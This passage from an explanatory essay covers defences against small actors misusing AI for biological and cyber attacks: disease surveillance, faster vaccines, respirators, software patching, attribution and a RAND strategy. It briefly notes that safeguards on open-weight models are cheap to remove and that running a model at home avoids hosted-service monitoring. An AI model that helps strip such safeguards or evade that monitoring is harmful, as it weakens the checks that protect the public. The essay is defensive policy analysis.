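Supplier checks and registers will miss some small actors, so the harm a country suffers also depends on what happens when monitoring fails. Suppose $n$ dangerous projects start each year, monitoring stops a share $P$ of them, a share $s$ of the rest succeed, and each success does harm $H$. The expected yearly harm is

$$E = n \times (1-P) \times s \times H$$

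If $P$ is 13%, as in the earlier example with 20% coverage, a regulator would have to raise it to about 56% to halve the expected harm. Defences that halve $s$ or $H$ have the same effect without anyone having to find the actors. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend putting more effort into such defences, because controlling who develops advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

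### A warning from the largest developers

Large developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, so a regulator who tests their models can learn what small actors may be able to do later, without identifying them. This approach avoids the base rate problem because testing a few dozen models is much easier than picking out ten people among a million.

Heim and Pilz want large developers to use the "critical period" before an ability spreads to warn governments and help build defences. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

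The government gets this warning only if a developer tests for the ability and reports it. The argument is also weaker for specialised biology models, which are cheap enough that a university group could build one with a dangerous ability before any large company does.

### Is the lead long enough?

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may be smaller in biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable to the best closed ones. Removing their safeguards was also cheap and easy.

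The table compares a lead of four to seven months with the time some defences take. Apart from the vaccine figures, the times are rough judgements.

| Defence | Time needed | Possible within the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known software flaw | Days to weeks, plus installation | Usually |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | 11 months for COVID, with an official goal of 100 days | Not yet |
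| Stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers | One to three years | Only in part |
| Cleaning the air in most workplaces | Many years | No |
| Replacing old control systems in power and water plants | Ten years or more | No |

Governments can start preparing before a capability is fully developed. AI models were already outscoring most expert virologists on written questions in early 2025, so a government that took those scores seriously has had well over a year to prepare. But governments can't tell from a warning about an AI model which pathogen someone might use, so biological preparation has to rely mostly on defences that work against many pathogens. These are among the slowest defences to build.

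### Finding an outbreak early

Harvard's Belfer Center finds that public health systems often notice a threat only after it has started to spread. If infections double every three days, they grow eightfold in nine days, so a warning nine days earlier would let the response begin with one-eighth as many people infected.

Sewage can reveal infections in people who have not seen a doctor. Peccia and colleagues (2020) measured the COVID virus in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut. Their measurements ran one to four days ahead of hospital admissions and six to eight days ahead of published test results. Most of the lead over published results came from slow reporting, since the measurements were at most two days ahead of the dates people were tested.

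The clearest success came in London in 2022, when health officials repeatedly found poliovirus in sewage and offered an extra vaccine dose to all children aged one to nine. Nobody there is known to have been paralysed. In New York State that year, officials began looking for the virus only after it had paralysed a man. Stored sewage samples showed it had been circulating for weeks before he fell ill.

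Those tests looked for a known virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could also reveal a new virus. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends sequencing 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft toilet waste at ten major airports, plus 16 million longer fragments from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

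So many fragments are necessary because very few would come from the new pathogen. Suppose the share is one in ten million (an invented figure) when 1% of travellers are infected. A day's sequencing would then contain 14,500 fragments from the pathogen. If the system needed 100 to raise an alarm, it could detect the pathogen when about one traveller in 14,500 was infected. At an assumed $1,000 per billion fragments, the airport sequencing would cost about $53 million a year, roughly the same as the earlier estimate for supplier checks and registration combined.

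Swabbing volunteers has worked on a smaller scale. A CDC programme at US airports found one COVID variant, BA.3, 43 days before anyone else reported it in North America. Hospitals can also find new pathogens by sequencing patient samples. In late December 2019, a commercial laboratory in China identified a new coronavirus in a sample from a Wuhan patient, but the genome did not become public for about two weeks, a delay that faster sequencing would not have fixed.

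Air sensors have a weaker record. The US government has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities, since 2003. GAO reported in 2015 that BioWatch had produced 149 positive results, none of them from an attack. Officials are now testing replacements. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) describes boxes in the New York subway that each hold about 16 detection technologies, with Austin, Miami and Seattle as possible further sites. A new sensor would need a very low false alarm rate to be more useful than BioWatch.

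### Making vaccines faster

Scientists published the COVID virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later, and Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December. This was very fast by past standards, but millions of people had already died. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, based on official COVID death counts, or 19.8 million when they included deaths those counts missed.

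Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, because developers could design a vaccine within days of seeing the genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. It plans to do much of the work beforehand by developing and testing prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) calculated that meeting this target for COVID, given countries' actual circumstances, would have saved about 8.3 million more lives.

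Nobody has yet met the target in a real pandemic, and political support for the work can disappear. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest type to redesign.

Prototype vaccines would probably help against many deliberate attacks. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that current AI tools can help people alter existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. It therefore treats the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses as the cornerstone of defence. Another War on the Rocks article (2026) warns that attackers can now design pathogens to defeat existing treatments and surveillance. Both could be right, since a prototype can save months of work even if it needs changes. But its value against a deliberately altered virus is uncertain, which is a reason not to depend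 on vaccines alone.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators and air cleaning work much the same way against any airborne pathogen, so people can use them before a vaccine exists. *The Four Pillars* argues that breathing is the weakest point in people's protection. Wealthy countries have largely stopped waterborne diseases, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there.

Researchers often estimate the risk indoors with the Wells–Riley model. If a person inhales $x$ infectious doses on average, the chance of infection is

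$$p = 1 - e^{-x}$$

With $x = 1$, the chance of infection is 63%. Suppose a respirator removes 90% of the particles a worker would inhale, and better filtration raises the room's clean air supply from 1 to 2.5 air changes an hour. Ignoring other ways the virus disappears from the air, the respirator alone would lower the chance to about 10%, and the cleaner air alone would lower it to about 33%. Together they would reduce $x$ to $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ and the chance of infection to about 4%.

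Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable rubber respirators for all vital workers and cleaning the air in all vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour. If 50 million Americans each needed a $40 respirator (both figures are assumptions), the stockpile would cost $2 billion. Their analysis assumes a near-worst-case pathogen and a near-best-case public response, so it shows what might be enough if people cooperate but doesn't predict how well a real country would do.

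Real-world results have been more modest. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) found that a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID by about 9%. The masks were cloth and surgical ones, which fit much less tightly than rubber respirators, and most people still did not wear them.

Trials of cleaner air have had mixed results. On a COVID ward in a Cambridge hospital, researchers found the virus in the air on most days when the air filters were off, but on none of the five days they tested with the filters running. But a small trial of air purifiers in residents' bedrooms at three Australian care homes found no clear overall reduction in respiratory infections. One likely reason is that people also breathe shared air elsewhere. In the 1940s, ultraviolet lamps greatly reduced measles in some American schools, but later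 trials found less benefit where children also mixed outside the classroom. Cleaning the air in a few rooms may therefore achieve little, while cleaning it in most of the places where people meet would be expensive.

### Repairing software before the attack

Software defenders can make better use of a short lead because a repair costs almost nothing to copy. They can use a powerful model to find flaws, then write and distribute repairs before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

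If the gap is four to seven months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November 2026. Those dates may be too early, since The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was still well behind.

There is good evidence that AI can help repair software flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

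Getting people to install a software fix is often harder than writing one. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. Western governments blamed North Korea, but a hospital that hadn't installed the fix would be just as exposed to a small actor with the same tool.

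Attackers can find some weaknesses without advanced AI. In 2021 criminals entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, a large US fuel supplier, with the password to an old account that lacked a second login check. The company shut its pipeline for about five days. Stronger logins, offline backups and a way to run equipment by hand would limit the damage from many attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Large technology companies can usually pay for such protection. Small hospitals and water companies may need public money and technical help, or the lead will mainly benefit organizations that were already well defended.

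### Working out who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. It can stop the same person from attacking again, and the prospect of it may deter others. In a simple model, someone attacks only if

$$B > qC$$

where $B$ is what they expect to gain, $q$ the chance of being identified and $C$ the cost to them if that happens. Better attribution raises $q$. For a government that could face sanctions or war, $C$ is very large, so even a modest increase in $q$ may be enough. For a person who expects to die in the attack, $C$ is close to zero and $q$ hardly matters. Someone who wants to be famous may even welcome being identified.

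Many small actors fall between these extremes. Diane Thompson, the hospital technician who infected her colleagues, had earlier falsified test results to hide an infection, so she evidently cared about being caught. Trained scientists also have careers and families to lose. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most of these graduates presumably have no wish to attack anyone, so the rarity of attacks is little evidence of how much the fear of punishment contributes.

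The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists the 2001 anthrax letters, Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak and COVID-19 as cases in which investigators struggled to establish the origin. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins for the anthrax letters. British investigators traced the foot-and-mouth virus to one site but could not say for certain which of two laboratories there had released it. In 2023 Asha George, who directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the United States lacked a plan for determining how and why biological events began.

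Software can sometimes recognise a laboratory's style in engineered DNA. In a 2020 competition, the best entry included the right laboratory among its ten guesses about 95% of the time, but it had learned from earlier designs by the same laboratories. A small actor who has never shared a design would not be in such data, so investigators would depend more on ordinary evidence such as purchases, messages and witnesses. The eight years of DNA order records that the new US policy requires could be very useful to them.

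Good defences can also deter attackers by reducing $B$, since an attack that a country can quickly contain achieves less. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a US strategy based on this idea. Such defences could influence some attackers who don't fear punishment, provided they care whether the attack succeeds.

### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy that combines these defences with monitoring. It contains nine measures, which fall into four groups.

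| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples | Likely value against small actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, access only for approved users | High for hosted models, lower for published ones |
| Limit access to materials | 1 | Screening of products and customers, including DNA orders | High if most suppliers take part |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring of AI use, sharing of warning signs | High if the person uses monitored services |
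| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution, rapid outbreak response | Weak as a threat, but early warning and response still limit harm |

The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections. RAND expects limits on materials and information to work best against lone individuals with few resources, and deterrence to matter more against well-funded groups and states.

If the measures fail independently, several mediocre ones can together stop most attempts. Four measures that each let 60% of attempts through would together let through 13%. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids both the access controls and the monitoring of a hosted service, and the two remaining measures would let through 36%.

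Sharing information can make the remaining checks more effective. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports that RAND wants a central system for sharing warning signs from AI companies and suppliers, because each sees only part of what a person does. Such a system would need strong privacy rules.

The strategy would be difficult to carry out. RAND cautions that some measures will take years and several will be less effective if the United States acts alone. According to War on the Rocks, the 2022 US biodefence strategy spread responsibility over fifteen federal agencies with overlapping powers. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that the necessary technologies largely exist but nobody has yet combined them into one system.

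RAND also designed the strategy for events at least ten times as severe as COVID, as Guerra explains on a RAND podcast. No small actor has come close to causing such an event. Small actors have carried out poisonings and contaminated food, and for those attacks, vigilant doctors and good local laboratories probably matter more than most of the nine measures.

### Can defence keep up?

An attacker needs only one method that works, while defenders have to prepare for many. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, though he thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. Heim and Pilz say that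 governments may need to delay the spread of abilities that are inherently hard to defend against, including by controlling access to computing power. Such controls would delay people who have to train their own models, but not those who can download one.

Poor countries have the least protection. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID vaccine, while most people in rich countries had. But wealth doesn't guarantee protection. The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world, yet more than a million Americans died of COVID. Protection also depends on public trust and competent leadership, which a government can't stockpile.

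Sewage monitoring, faster vaccines and software repairs are worth having even if no small actor ever attacks. The National Academies' *Making the Nation Safer* (2002) pointed out that investments against bioterrorism also protect people from natural disease. Marani and colleagues (2021) estimated from past natural epidemics alone that the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID is about 2% in any year. Monitoring and vaccines would help in such a pandemic and after a laboratory accident, and software repairs stop ordinary criminals every day.

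Defence is easier to justify than monitoring when nobody knows how many dangerous projects exist, because it can be useful even if there are none. If no dangerous buyer ever places an order, DNA checks take up honest customers' time and money for little direct benefit, whereas clean air in a hospital may prevent infections every winter. For poor countries, the strongest case is for measures with everyday uses, such as local laboratories that can diagnose common diseases as well as new ones. Rich countries have a selfish reason to help pay for them, because an outbreak that starts abroad can reach their cities within days.
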